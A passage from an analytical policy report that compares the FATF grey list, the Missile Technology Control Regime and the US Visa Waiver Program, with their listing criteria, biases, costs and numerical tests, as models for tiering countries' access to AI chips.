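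Part of that gap follows from the listing rules, because an action plan can require such a law and the country then can't leave the list until it passes one. The plan and the threat of the blacklist might therefore produce reforms without any pressure from banks. Morse supports the market explanation by showing that countries where cross-border banking matters most acted fastest. In many listed countries, the banking association lobbied for stricter rules on its own industry. In the Philippines, foreign banks' lending barely changed at first, but it fell steeply as the country stayed on the list and the FATF threatened to move it to a worse one. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then pressed the government to act.

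Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that governments reform because they fear the list, but doubt that the fear is justified and call it a "rational myth". If they are right, the grey list works only as long as governments continue to fear it. A government that controls AI chips can apply pressure more directly, by withholding the chips.

### Laws on paper and laws in force

The FATF (2022) reviewed its network's evaluations of 120 jurisdictions and reported that 76 per cent had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The results on effectiveness were far worse:

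- 97 per cent had low or moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector.
- Only 10 per cent supervised banks and other firms effectively.
- 52 per cent had adequate laws on disclosing who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective in this area.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The FATF updated the technical ratings from later follow-up reports where it could, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some of them years old. It therefore counted new laws but not any later improvement in enforcement. This difference in timing alone is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap on company ownership, and the FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

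According to Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, 96 per cent of states meet or largely meet the requirement to criminalize money laundering, yet in field experiments banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst. Some governments reform enough to leave the grey list and then return to it. According to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, Kenya and Nigeria have each joined it twice since 2011.

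It is harder to say whether listing reduces crime. Morse reports that countries that adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but warns that a government worried about terrorism will be taking other measures at the same time. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Inspectors of chip controls would face a similar problem, because checking whether customs officers enforce a country's export law would take much longer than reading it.

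### Whether the list is biased

An opinion article in the South African publication Business Report (2025) argues that the grey list is made up mainly of geopolitical adversaries, poor or non-aligned countries and states in conflict, while financial centres in the US, the UK and the EU escape similar scrutiny. The list after October 2026 partly fits this description. Of its 18 jurisdictions, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich, and none is a member of the FATF. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) found a similar pattern in the evaluations, where large, wealthy, white-majority countries received more favourable ratings than others.

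This pattern doesn't prove bias, because rich governments can afford more inspectors and prosecutors and may have better systems. In the 2022 review, more than 80 per cent of FATF members scored well on understanding their risks, compared with 19 per cent of the countries that belong only to regional bodies. Better administration could explain that gap, but so could lenient grading among peers. FATF members also write the standards for everyone else, and South Africa is the only African member.

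Part of the dispute is about what the tests measure. The FATF rates a country's controls, but a country with good controls can still handle more dirty money than a badly run country with a small financial system. Morse gives the example of the United States, which has strong laws but also the world's biggest financial system, so the sums would be huge even if criminals owned only 1 per cent of the money passing through. Governments setting tiers for compute would also have to choose whether to judge countries by how well they guard their chips or by how many they have.

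**The United Arab Emirates** is rich, friendly with Western governments and home to a major financial centre, Dubai. The FATF still grey-listed it in March 2022, and removed it in February 2024. The reforms the FATF credited included a special court for financial crime, according to Investment International. Transparency International's *Unfinished business* argued that the country still had much to prove. The European Commission soon proposed taking the UAE off the EU's high-risk list, but the European Parliament blocked this in April 2024. Parliament let a later proposal through in July 2025 (Nair, 2025, *EU votes to remove UAE from 'high-risk' money-laundering list*).

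The UAE's quick exit does not by itself show favouritism, since its 23 months on the list were about the same as Croatia's and Côte d'Ivoire's. But the FATF publishes only a short summary of its reasons for removing a country, so outsiders can't check the inspectors' judgement.

Pakistan left the grey list in February 2015, when the FATF credited it with "significant progress", according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*. The FATF listed it again in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after it had completed two action plans with 34 items in total. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in 2021 that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. The voting rules make this possible in principle, because the status quo stands when members can't agree, and a government can keep a rival listed by preventing agreement at every stage. However, India did not stop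 the FATF from removing Pakistan once Pakistan had finished its plans.

Russia's absence from the grey list is hard to explain if Western governments control it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has never listed it. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025), in *Transparency International deplores EU Parliament failure to oppose UAE delisting*, reported that the European Commission had agreed to assess Russia for the EU's own list. Listing by the FATF needs consensus among its members, which include China. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, also sees limits on how far the United States can steer the organisation. But Russia's absence is poor evidence that the list is neutral, because powerful friends may protect a country from listing as effectively as good controls.

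The FATF answers the charge by saying that it applies the same published tests to every country. It has listed its own members, including South Africa and Turkey, and once threatened to suspend Turkey for slow reform. IFC Review's *A united front*, which defends the list, counts 29 countries that left it in five years, including major financial centres. Since October 2024 the FATF has also prioritised richer jurisdictions when choosing which countries to review.

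These replies are fairly convincing about the score-based route onto the list, provided the assessors grade powerful countries as strictly as weak ones. They are less convincing about discretionary decisions, such as whether a country has "largely addressed" a vaguely worded action or when to escalate.

### Who bears the cost

The financial losses fall most heavily on poorer countries. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that listing cuts capital inflows by about 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, considers low-income countries that rely on foreign aid and investment particularly at risk. The evidence on aid is mixed. De Koker and colleagues linked listing to lower development aid and lending, but Case-Ruchala and Nance found no fall in World Bank aid.

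Grey listing also hurts families who depend on money from relatives abroad, because banks apply the same customer checks to remittances. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have only one each, Morse said, and it can charge more for its services. Vanuatu and Nauru had none for a time. The grey list contributed to these withdrawals, along with other rules such as the Basel III standards on bank capital. The FATF has since urged banks to judge customers individually, but it cannot make a bank keep an unprofitable client.

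Charities that work in listed countries face delayed or refused transfers, and their own governments sometimes restrict them further. The FATF's recommendation 8 asks states to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorist financiers. In December 2020 Turkey, under pressure over its evaluation, passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend association officials who faced terrorism charges. The FATF revised the recommendation in 2023 to discourage blanket restrictions of this kind.

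Listing can also push money out of the system the FATF wants to monitor. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unrecorded flows around the time of listing, which suggests that some of the missing money moved through informal channels. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their figures leave out cryptocurrency and many money-transfer businesses, so they can't say how much of the lost bank traffic went there.

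## Joining, or promising to follow, the missile export control regime

A government can work out from the FATF's published thresholds whether it faces a review. The published thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) apply to missiles, not countries. Its members decide in private which countries to admit, and any member can block an admission.

### What the regime controls

The G7 countries announced the regime in April 1987, after talks that began in secret in 1983. They wanted to make it harder for other states to obtain missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members extended the aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The regime now has 35 members, officially called "partners", which share a set of export guidelines and an annex listing the items covered.

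Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, their main subsystems (such as engines and guidance sets), and the factories that produce them. The category includes space launchers because much the same rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. Category II covers other missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 km, and a long list of parts and materials, most of which also have civilian uses.

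Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, governments start from "a strong presumption to deny" any Category I export, whatever its purpose. They may approve one on "rare occasions", if the buyer's government gives a binding promise to use the item only as stated and not to pass it on. They may not export factories for Category I items. They judge Category II exports case by case, considering factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will obtain the item.

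A missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, so its advertised figures don't settle its category. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page from an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, records that the United States and China agreed in a joint statement of October 1994 to count any missile able to deliver 500 kg over 300 km, whatever its maker had advertised or demonstrated. Suppose a company in the invented country of Ardenia advertises a missile that carries 400 kg over 380 km. The advertised payload is below the threshold, but if the missile could also carry 500 kg over 310 km, it would count as Category I.

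### An understanding without inspectors

The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding". It creates no legal obligations and has no means of verifying compliance. It has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. Each government licenses its own exports, and the guidelines leave every decision to its "sole and sovereign judgement". Members share information about the licences they refuse. Under a "no-undercut" policy, a member should consult another before selling an item that the other has refused to sell.

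Members take every collective decision by consensus, so one objection can block a new member or an amendment to the annex (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, a 2022 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI). The closest thing to rules of procedure is a compendium of past decisions, which isn't public.

The same rule seems to make it impossible to expel a member against its will. Russia and Ukraine are both members, and Russia was chairing the regime when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia remained chair until that October and is still a member.

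### Member, adherent and "MTCR adherent"

Countries outside the regime can also gain a recognised standing by promising to follow its rules. The regime lists such countries as "adherents", but American law uses "MTCR adherent" for a different group, which includes all the members.

| Standing | What the country must do | Who judges | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Apply, and satisfy the members that its export controls work | Every existing member | A veto, shared intelligence, and relief from US missile sanctions |
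| Adherent recognised by the regime | Declare in writing that it has matching controls and will follow future changes | Nobody | A place on the regime's list, some meetings and materials, briefings from the chair |
| "MTCR adherent" in US law | Join the regime, or control missile technology under an understanding with the United States | The US government | Relief from US missile sanctions, with exceptions |

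According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen efforts against proliferation, whether its commitment will last, and whether it has effective export control laws and enforces them. Teams from four member countries visit the applicant's capital. These criteria are all relevant to safety, but the regime has no formal list of requirements and no scoring. Brockmann and colleagues found that members also weigh their own interests, including disputes unrelated to missiles.

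According to the regime, membership gives a country "no entitlement to obtain technology from another Partner". The regime's guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members. *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, by the former official Van Diepen, explains that the United States was stricter still. From September 1993 it generally declined to support members' missile programmes unless it had supported them before 1987. In practice it helped only Britain and France with strategic missiles, and only Japan and the European Space Agency with space launchers. Membership can still help an application slightly, because exporting governments take it into account.

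China, Israel and others had made unilateral promises to follow the regime since the early 1990s, and the members set up a formal adherence procedure in 2014. A country writes to the French foreign ministry to say that its controls are consistent with the guidelines and annex, and commits itself to "any subsequent changes", according to a plenary statement in WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*. Slides from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade list the rewards as access to some meetings and presentations and briefings from the chair. Three countries had used the procedure by the end of 2022, and there are now four adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. No member has to approve an adherent, so Turkey, which has blocked Cyprus's membership for years, could not stop it from becoming an adherent. Nobody has to check a country's declaration, which is the procedure's weakness.

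American law offers the most concrete benefit. Section 2797b of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, requires the president to penalise foreign companies that knowingly trade in annex items for missiles in a country that is not an MTCR adherent. For Category II items, the company loses US government contracts and export licences for missile technology for two years. For Category I items, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for military goods for at least two years. If the trade contributed substantially to the missile programme, the president must also ban the company's products from the United States.

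The exemption covers sales that an adherent's own laws authorise, unless the seller obtained the authorisation by fraud, and all sales to buyers in adherent countries. If Ardenia were a member, an Ardenian company could sell guidance parts abroad under an Ardenian licence, and a foreign company could sell such parts to Ardenia, without facing US sanctions. The United States must also drop its sanctions against a company if an adherent prosecutes it and the president certifies that the prosecution was comprehensive and satisfactory. American officials thus rely on the adherent's licensing office and courts to do work they would otherwise do themselves.

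The U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* (sections 2797b-2 and 2797c) defines an adherent as a country that participates in the regime, or that controls missile technology under an international understanding with the United States. A letter to Paris alone does not seem to be enough. If the understanding dates from after 1 January 2000, the country must either agree specifically not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries or accept that the United States may impose sanctions anyway. A country that accepts the second condition gets much less protection, because the president can override its exemption from sanctions.

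When the United States acts to make a country an adherent, the president must send Congress an assessment of that country's record on proliferation. The head of US intelligence must separately report any credible information that the country has engaged in the forbidden trade in the previous two years. Neither report sets a standard the country must meet, but officials must put the evidence in writing. The regime requires nothing similar in public before it admits a member.

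### How five applicants fared

In the 1980s Argentina was developing a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with Egypt and Iraq. Brockmann and colleagues write that revelations about how the programme had bought technology from several Western states helped bring about the regime's rapid expansion in the early 1990s. Argentina cancelled the missile under American pressure before becoming a member in 1993. Scrapping it was a technical step that outsiders could confirm. Politically, President Carlos Menem wanted closer relations with Washington.

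Members agreed to admit Brazil at their meeting in Bonn in October 1995. That month Brazil enacted a law controlling exports of sensitive goods, which gave it the legal basis that members look for. It kept its satellite launcher programme, even though the annex puts large launchers in the same category as missiles, so members had to trust its intentions as well as its laws. Joining didn't bring American help with the rocket, because the 1993 policy discouraged support for new members' launchers.

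South Korea's own missiles made it difficult for the country to join the regime. The guidelines restrict exports, not what members may build, but from 1993 the United States generally wanted new members to give up missiles above the 300 km and 500 kg threshold unless they were recognised nuclear powers. In January 2001 Seoul and Washington agreed that South Korea could build missiles up to that limit, and it joined the regime the same year. They raised the permitted range to 800 km in October 2012 and abolished the limit in 2021. Although the threshold was technical, the two allies could renegotiate it between themselves, and South Korea's membership was never in doubt.

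A single veto delayed India's entry to the regime. India announced in 2005 that it would follow the guidelines unilaterally, and President Obama backed its membership in November 2010, but Italy vetoed its application in October 2015. Press reports linked the veto to India's prosecution of two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen in 2012. India let the second marine go home in May 2016 and joined the regime on 27 June, after what NTI calls a "deal" with Italy. Because India had already promised to follow the rules in 2005, its relations with Italy probably changed far more than its export controls in the eight months between veto and admission. India also did not have to give up its long-range nuclear missiles, although it is not one of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

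China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines. The United States imposed sanctions in August 1993 over missile exports to Pakistan, and in a joint statement in October 1994 it agreed to lift them. The regime's members later invited China to join and repeated the invitation in 1998. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned a Chinese company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, and a Pakistani missile organisation for proliferation, according to notes in the copy of the *Arms Export Control Act* published by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control.

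China applied for membership in 2004. The United States and several other members opposed it, and Washington cited weaknesses in China's controls on missile exports. Some evidence supports that technical objection, but it also suits the United States as China's rival. Russia, which is on better terms with China, supported the application in 2008. The regime has never published a list of what China would need to fix, whereas the FATF does so in its action plans. NTI still described the application as under review when it stopped updating its page in April 2026.

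Politics has also kept out countries that few people suspect of spreading missiles. Russia has refused every EU or NATO applicant since Bulgaria joined in 2004, and at least nine more EU countries have applied. Only India has joined since then.

### Did it slow the spread of missiles?

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that the regime has been credited with "slowing or stopping" missile programmes. The Condor II missile is the best single example, since it depended on foreign suppliers and Argentina did abandon it. But it is hard to separate the regime's effect from that of direct American pressure, and Argentina had other reasons to stop, including the cost.

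In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia tens of DF-3 missiles with a range of 3,000 km. NTI describes this as the only transfer of missiles with a range above 600 km, apart from American sales to Britain, and says none has followed. That is hard to reconcile with widespread reports that North Korea supplied its Nodong missile, which has a range of about 1,000 km or more, to Pakistan and Iran in the 1990s. If those reports are right, the regime restrained its members' sales but did not stop a determined outsider from selling.

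The regime's membership has the same gap. Brockmann and colleagues count 13 states that exported newly made complete missile systems with ranges above 280 km between 1987 and 2021, eight of which are now members. China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea are all past or current suppliers outside the regime. Export controls also can't stop a country from designing its own missiles once it has enough engineers, and Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge that missiles of various ranges have spread during the regime's lifetime. The regime's most likely effect is to delay missile programs and make them more expensive, mostly for countries that needed parts from members. Nobody can say how many countries would have missiles today without it.

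Critics have long called the regime a cartel that protects countries with missiles and holds back the technology of poorer ones. Brockmann and colleagues report that this complaint faded in the 2000s, particularly after 2004, when the UN Security Council required all states to have effective export controls. The complaint returned when China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution about the effect of export controls on peaceful science. Defenders reply that the guidelines do not favour members and are not meant to obstruct national space programmes.

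That reply is correct on paper, but American practice fits the complaint better. The United States continued to support the strategic missiles of Britain and France while generally refusing such help to newer members. The cut-off had a non-proliferation reason, since each new programme that Washington helped would have added a missile power. But it depended on which countries already had American support in 1987, and a country could do nothing to change that.

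### The United States rewrites its reading of the rules

Large drones fall into Category I if they meet the range and payload thresholds, even though they are much slower than missiles. From 2017, the United States asked the other members to relax this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). When it could not get consensus, it changed its own interpretation, and from July 2020 it treated some large drones with top speeds below 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Ford, the assistant secretary of state in charge of the policy, defended this as a responsible way to apply the guidelines. Close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to make the change, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.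 The Biden administration kept it.

President Biden went further in a memorandum on 3 January 2025. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) announced more flexibility to supply Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The ban on exporting complete factories remained, as did the general policy of not supporting military missiles in countries outside the regime. Van Diepen concludes that the memorandum apparently ended the traditional American refusal to export any Category I item to non-members. The quality of a country's export controls is a safety-relevant criterion, but the White House named no countries and did not say how it would measure that quality, so a government hoping to qualify had no standard to work towards.

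In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to reconsider the restrictions on Category I items for certain partners, according to WorldECR's *Trump orders overhaul of weapons export controls to fast-track foreign sales* (2025). *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that on 15 September the State Department announced it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The department now considers each sale under its general policy on conventional arms, without the presumption of denial. Its reasons included American competitiveness, new markets and the growing use of drones in war.

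The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, and for sales to the United Arab Emirates, according to Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025). Neither country is a member or a listed adherent. Ukraine has been a member since 1998, yet Kuramitsu reports that the United States was not selling or giving it large drones because it feared the technology would fall into enemy hands. That concern is legitimate, since Ukraine is fighting a war on its own territory, but the contrast also shows that formal standing in the regime does little to determine what a country can get from its biggest supplier.

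Supporters of the American changes argue that refusing sales no longer keeps drones out of buyers' hands, because China and Turkey will sell them instead. The danger may also be smaller than the old rule assumed. The Congressional Research Service cites two RAND reports that played down the risk of countries turning drones into cruise missiles. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the reforms so far as modest and recommends that the United States overcome the presumption of denial altogether.

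Van Diepen worries that if Washington stretches its "national discretion" to help its friends, other suppliers could do the same for theirs, including countries hostile to the United States. He adds that selling space technology to selected non-members makes it harder to oppose Iranian and North Korean launchers on the ground that a launcher is a missile in disguise. The supporters are right that refusals work poorly when other countries sell the same product. Their argument is weaker for items that few countries can make, where one seller's restraint still makes a difference, and weakest if each exception encourages the remaining suppliers to make exceptions too.

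In 2026 the United States continued in the same direction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) describes Trump's February order that arms sales should help to build American production capacity, which is a geopolitical criterion. A new space transportation policy, issued on 20 August, gave the State and Commerce Departments until 18 December to update export controls so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies and partners. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* welcomes the August policy but warns that the detailed regulations have barely reflected earlier changes of this kind.

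## Numerical tests and discretion in the US Visa Waiver Program

American law relieves MTCR adherents of missile sanctions without setting a standard that their export controls must meet. Congress did set standards for the Visa Waiver Program, which allows visa-free visits of up to 90 days. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Aliens and Nationality*, lists what participating governments must do and sets numerical limits for some of these requirements. It also allows the US government to turn down a country that has met every condition.

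Congress created the programme as a trial in 1986 and made it permanent in 2000. The programme had 42 participants in October 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program* (2024). Visitors used it to enter the United States 22.9 million times in fiscal year 2019, which was 31 per cent of all short-term visitor entries. Its two official missions are to strengthen national security and to bring in tourists, according to the Service's *Adding Countries to the Visa Waiver Program* (2024).

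### The conditions and who checks them

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the programme in consultation with the State Department. A country has to meet eight main conditions.

| Condition | What the country must show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Visa refusals | A refusal rate below 3 per cent for visitor visas | US consular officers, who grant or refuse the visas |
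| Passports | Electronic, fraud-resistant passports, and equipment to check them at the border | The country's own certificate |
| Lost passports | A report within 24 hours of learning of a loss or theft | The country's reports, mostly through an Interpol database |
| Information sharing | A working agreement to share data on travellers who may be a threat | DHS and the State Department, which see what arrives |
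| Screening | Checks on foreigners against Interpol's records | The country's own certificate |
| Repatriation | Acceptance of its nationals within three weeks of a final US removal order | US officials carrying out removals |
| Reciprocity | The same privileges for US citizens | US officials and American travellers |
| Security | No harm to US law enforcement or security interests | A DHS evaluation and a separate US intelligence assessment |

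The Secretary of State nominates a country. DHS then evaluates it, sends Congress a written explanation and designates it as a member. The Secretary of Homeland Security may refuse a country that meets all eight conditions, or withdraw its status later, "for any reason". No court may review the decision or the government's calculation of the refusal rate.

### How the refusal rate works

The refusal rate covers one fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

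Refusal rate = visitor visas refused ÷ (visitor visas granted + visitor visas refused)

A country's visa refusal rate must be below 3.0 per cent in the last full year. A country that misses this threshold can still qualify if its rate averaged below 2 per cent over two years and was below 2.5 per cent in either year.

Suppose the invented country of Ardenia wants to join the program. In one year, American consular officers decide 25,000 visa applications from Ardenians and refuse 700 of them. The refusal rate is 2.8 per cent, so Ardenia passes. If they refuse 750, or about one more a week, the rate is exactly 3.0 per cent and Ardenia fails.

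Now suppose the officers refuse those 750 people, but another 5,000 Ardenians with steady jobs and families at home also apply and all get visas. The rate falls to 750 ÷ 30,000, or 2.5 per cent. Ardenia passes, although its passports, police and borders have not changed.

### Reviews, probation and removal

After a country joins, most of its visitors no longer apply for visas, so the government needs another measure. The statute uses a "disqualification rate", which counts what happens at the border and afterwards:

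Disqualification rate = (people turned away at the border or who withdrew their application to enter + people admitted who broke the terms of their stay) ÷ people who applied to enter

Suppose that 200,000 Ardenians arrive in a year. Border officers turn 800 away, and another 4,200 stay too long or work illegally. The rate is 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5 per cent. A country with a rate between 2 and 3.5 per cent goes on probation for up to two full fiscal years, and loses its membership if the rate is still 2 per cent or more at the end. If 6,200 Ardenians had stayed too long or worked illegally, instead of 4,200, the rate would be 3.5 per cent and DHS would have to remove Ardenia without probation. The removal takes effect at the start of the second fiscal year after the finding, so a finding in March 2027 would end visa-free travel on 1 October 2028. A country with a total of 100 or fewer refusals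 and violations is exempt from this automatic removal.

DHS can calculate the overstay rate only if it knows who has left. It matches arrivals with departures recorded on airline and ship passenger lists, so a tourist who flies to Los Angeles and drives into Mexico may appear to have overstayed.

The statute also requires DHS to end a country's membership immediately if an emergency there threatens US law enforcement or security interests. The listed emergencies are the overthrow of an elected government, war on the country's territory, a severe breakdown of law and order, a severe economic collapse, and any other extraordinary event that creates such a threat. The country can return after six months if the emergency has ended and its visa refusal rate during that time was below 3 per cent.

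DHS must also review every member at least once every two years and report to Congress, but its reports have often been late. Its inspector general found in 2012 that 11 of 36 reports had missed the two-year cycle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that about a quarter were at least five months overdue as of October 2015. The Congressional Research Service says DHS has since made progress.

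The same auditors found a more serious gap in May 2016. More than a third of members had not shared any information on terrorists' identities under the agreements they had signed, and a similar proportion had shared no criminal records. The law requires DHS to remove a country that does not share such information, but only after DHS and the State Department jointly determine that it isn't doing so. DHS removed no countries but set timetables for those concerned, and information sharing improved. That may have been better for security than expelling a dozen allies, but it shows that a mandatory penalty can depend on a finding that officials are free not to make.

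### Two removals and a probation

The last members to lose their status were Argentina in 2002 and Uruguay in 2003, and the disqualification formula does not seem to have decided either case.

Argentina's economy collapsed in December 2001, and the United States removed the country from the programme in February 2002. The removal came too quickly to have followed the numerical formula, which would have given Argentina more than a year's notice. The Justice Department, which ran the programme before DHS existed, noted that Argentine travel to the United States had fallen between 1998 and 2000, while border officers were turning more Argentines away and immigration officers were arresting more of them inside the country. More than 2,500 had also travelled through the United States between 1999 and 2001 to claim refugee status in Canada.

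Uruguay followed in April 2003, after a recession led more of its citizens to enter without visas and then live and work illegally. In 2002 border officers were two to three times as likely to turn away a Uruguayan as the average temporary visitor. Uruguayans who arrived by air also appeared to overstay at more than twice the average rate. Neither comparison uses the statutory limits of 2 and 3.5 per cent.

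In the same round of reviews, the US government put Belgium on probation because not all Belgian passports were machine-readable and it doubted that Belgium was reporting lost and stolen ones properly. DHS reviewed Belgium again in 2005 and ended the probation. Belgium's government was responsible for these failings, yet it got two years to fix them, while Uruguay lost its membership when its citizens were escaping a recession. This difference makes some sense as a way to limit illegal immigration, since a government can replace its passports faster than it can end a recession, but less sense as a way to reward good conduct.

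DHS imposed a milder penalty on Hungary in August 2023, saying that the country could not satisfy the programme's requirements and that its simplified naturalisation process was open to fraud. Hungarians remained in the programme, but their ESTA, the online authorisation that every visa-free traveller needs, became valid for one year and one entry instead of two years and multiple entries. The Embassy of Hungary in Washington announced in *DHS Removes Restrictions on Hungary's Designation in the Visa Waiver Program* that the normal terms would return after 30 September 2025.

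### Who got in, and when

In 2005 the Bush administration gave "road maps" to 13 countries that wanted to join. Some complained that the road maps had no milestones or timetables, so they could not measure their progress. FATF action plans, by contrast, include deadlines. For many of the 13 countries the main obstacle was the visa refusal rate. In 2007 Congress let DHS waive the refusal-rate limit for a country with a rate of up to 10 per cent if it met the security conditions, had cooperated on counterterrorism and had seen a sustained fall in refusals.

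DHS used this power in November and December 2008 to admit the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, South Korea and Malta. It first had to certify that it could verify the departure of 97 per cent of foreigners leaving the United States by air, and critics disputed whether it had met that condition. The power lapsed on 1 July 2009 because DHS had not added biometric checks, such as face recognition, to the exit system. In July 2022 those checks covered about 80 per cent of the relevant travellers, and the border agency had given up on reaching 97 per cent because it relies on airlines that take part voluntarily. A country with a refusal rate of 5 per cent could therefore qualify in early 2009 but not a year later, regardless of its own conduct.

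Poland was not one of the eight. It worked with DHS for more than a decade and joined in November 2019, after its refusal rate for that fiscal year fell below 3 per cent. Three more countries joined over the next five years.

| Country | Refusal rate that counted | Date of designation | Days until a new year's rate replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2.7% (fiscal 2020) | 28 September 2021 | 2 |
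| Israel | 2.3% (fiscal 2022) | 27 September 2023 | 3 |
| Qatar | 2.5% (fiscal 2023) | 24 September 2024 | 6 |

Because the test uses the last full fiscal year, a qualifying rate expires on the following 30 September. Three designations in the final week of a fiscal year are unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials seem to have treated the 3 per cent limit as binding and hurried to complete the other requirements before the rate expired.

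They were less strict about which limit applied. Another paragraph of the statute, apparently left over from the trial period, limits new countries to the two-year average of 2 per cent, with no 3 per cent alternative. Croatia's rate was 4 per cent in fiscal 2019 and 2.7 per cent in 2020, so it could not have met that test.

Israel's refusal rate was between 3 and 8.6 per cent in every year from fiscal 2008 to 2021, then 2.3 per cent for a single year. Two of its policies were also obstacles. Israeli law prohibited sharing fingerprint data with foreign authorities, though in 2017 Israel and the United States reportedly agreed on an arrangement for people with criminal records. Israel also faced accusations of discriminating against Arab Americans, and US citizens on the Palestinian population registry could not enter without advance permission. Israel changed its entry rules, and before designating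 the country, DHS monitored whether Palestinian Americans could enter in practice.

Qatar was the first Gulf state to join the programme. DHS announced that Qatar had met "stringent security requirements", and in the same statement called it an exceptional partner and described the decision as further evidence of a strategic partnership. Qatar passed the numerical test, so the announcement does not prove that politics replaced the test. But several countries may pass in a given year, and officials choose which of them to nominate.

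### Romania passes, then doesn't

The Biden administration designated Romania for the Visa Waiver Program on 9 January 2025, less than two weeks before it left office. On 25 March, a week before the change was due to take effect, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paused it for a review, and on 2 May it withdrew the designation. In *DHS Announces the Rescission of Romania's Designation into the Visa Waiver Program* (2025), the department cited the new administration's focus on border and immigration security and the need to protect the programme's integrity. It also said that the previous administration had acted despite security concerns, but did not identify them.

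DHS added that Romania might be reconsidered if it met the statutory criteria. Romania Insider's *US eliminates Romania from Visa Waiver program* points out that DHS did not say which criterion Romania had failed, although the previous administration had found that Romania met them all. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS pauses and then rescinds Romania's Visa Waiver Program designation* records that a DHS official also thanked Romania for its close partnership on security.

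DHS may have had a good reason that it could not publish, but the law did not require it to have one. Romania now has no stated defect to correct, so it is in a worse position than a country on the FATF's grey list, which knows what its action plan requires.

### A number that the judge produces

To join the program, a country must keep its visitor visa refusal rate within a set limit. American officials decide those visa applications, and other American officials decide whether the country may join. US immigration law presumes that every applicant for a visitor visa intends to stay for good, and most refusals happen because the applicant cannot prove otherwise. Someone with savings, a secure job and children at home can usually make a better case than an unemployed 22-year-old. The rate therefore depends heavily on a country's prosperity and on who chooses to apply, and only indirectly on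 how its government behaves.

To prevent manipulation of the refusal rate, Congress barred consular officers from knowingly filing a refusal in the wrong category to keep a country's rate under the limit, and it required the US ambassador or acting head of mission to certify the figures each year. These rules protect the programme against officers who favour a candidate country, but they do not protect a candidate from unusually strict officers. Deliberate manipulation would be hard to organise across thousands of separate interviews, but a consulate that becomes more cautious will raise the rate even if its applicants are no different from last year's.

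A House committee report in 2000 recorded the criticism that the refusal rate was "not sufficiently probative", because it reflects officers' decisions rather than visitors' behaviour. The programme's planners had preferred to use overstays but lacked reliable data. DHS has published overstay rates since January 2016. In fiscal 2022 the average was 1.3 per cent for member countries and 7.2 per cent for others. That gap does not show that the refusal rate selects countries well, because members needed low refusal rates to join and many are rich. Overstay data would still be a better basis for judging a candidate, despite the problems with land borders, because they record what its citizens did. Like the refusal rate, however, they would not measure the government's conduct.

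The same mistake would be easy to make with chips. If BIS ranked countries by the share of their buyers' licence applications it refused, a country's rank would partly reflect how cautious American licensing officers were.

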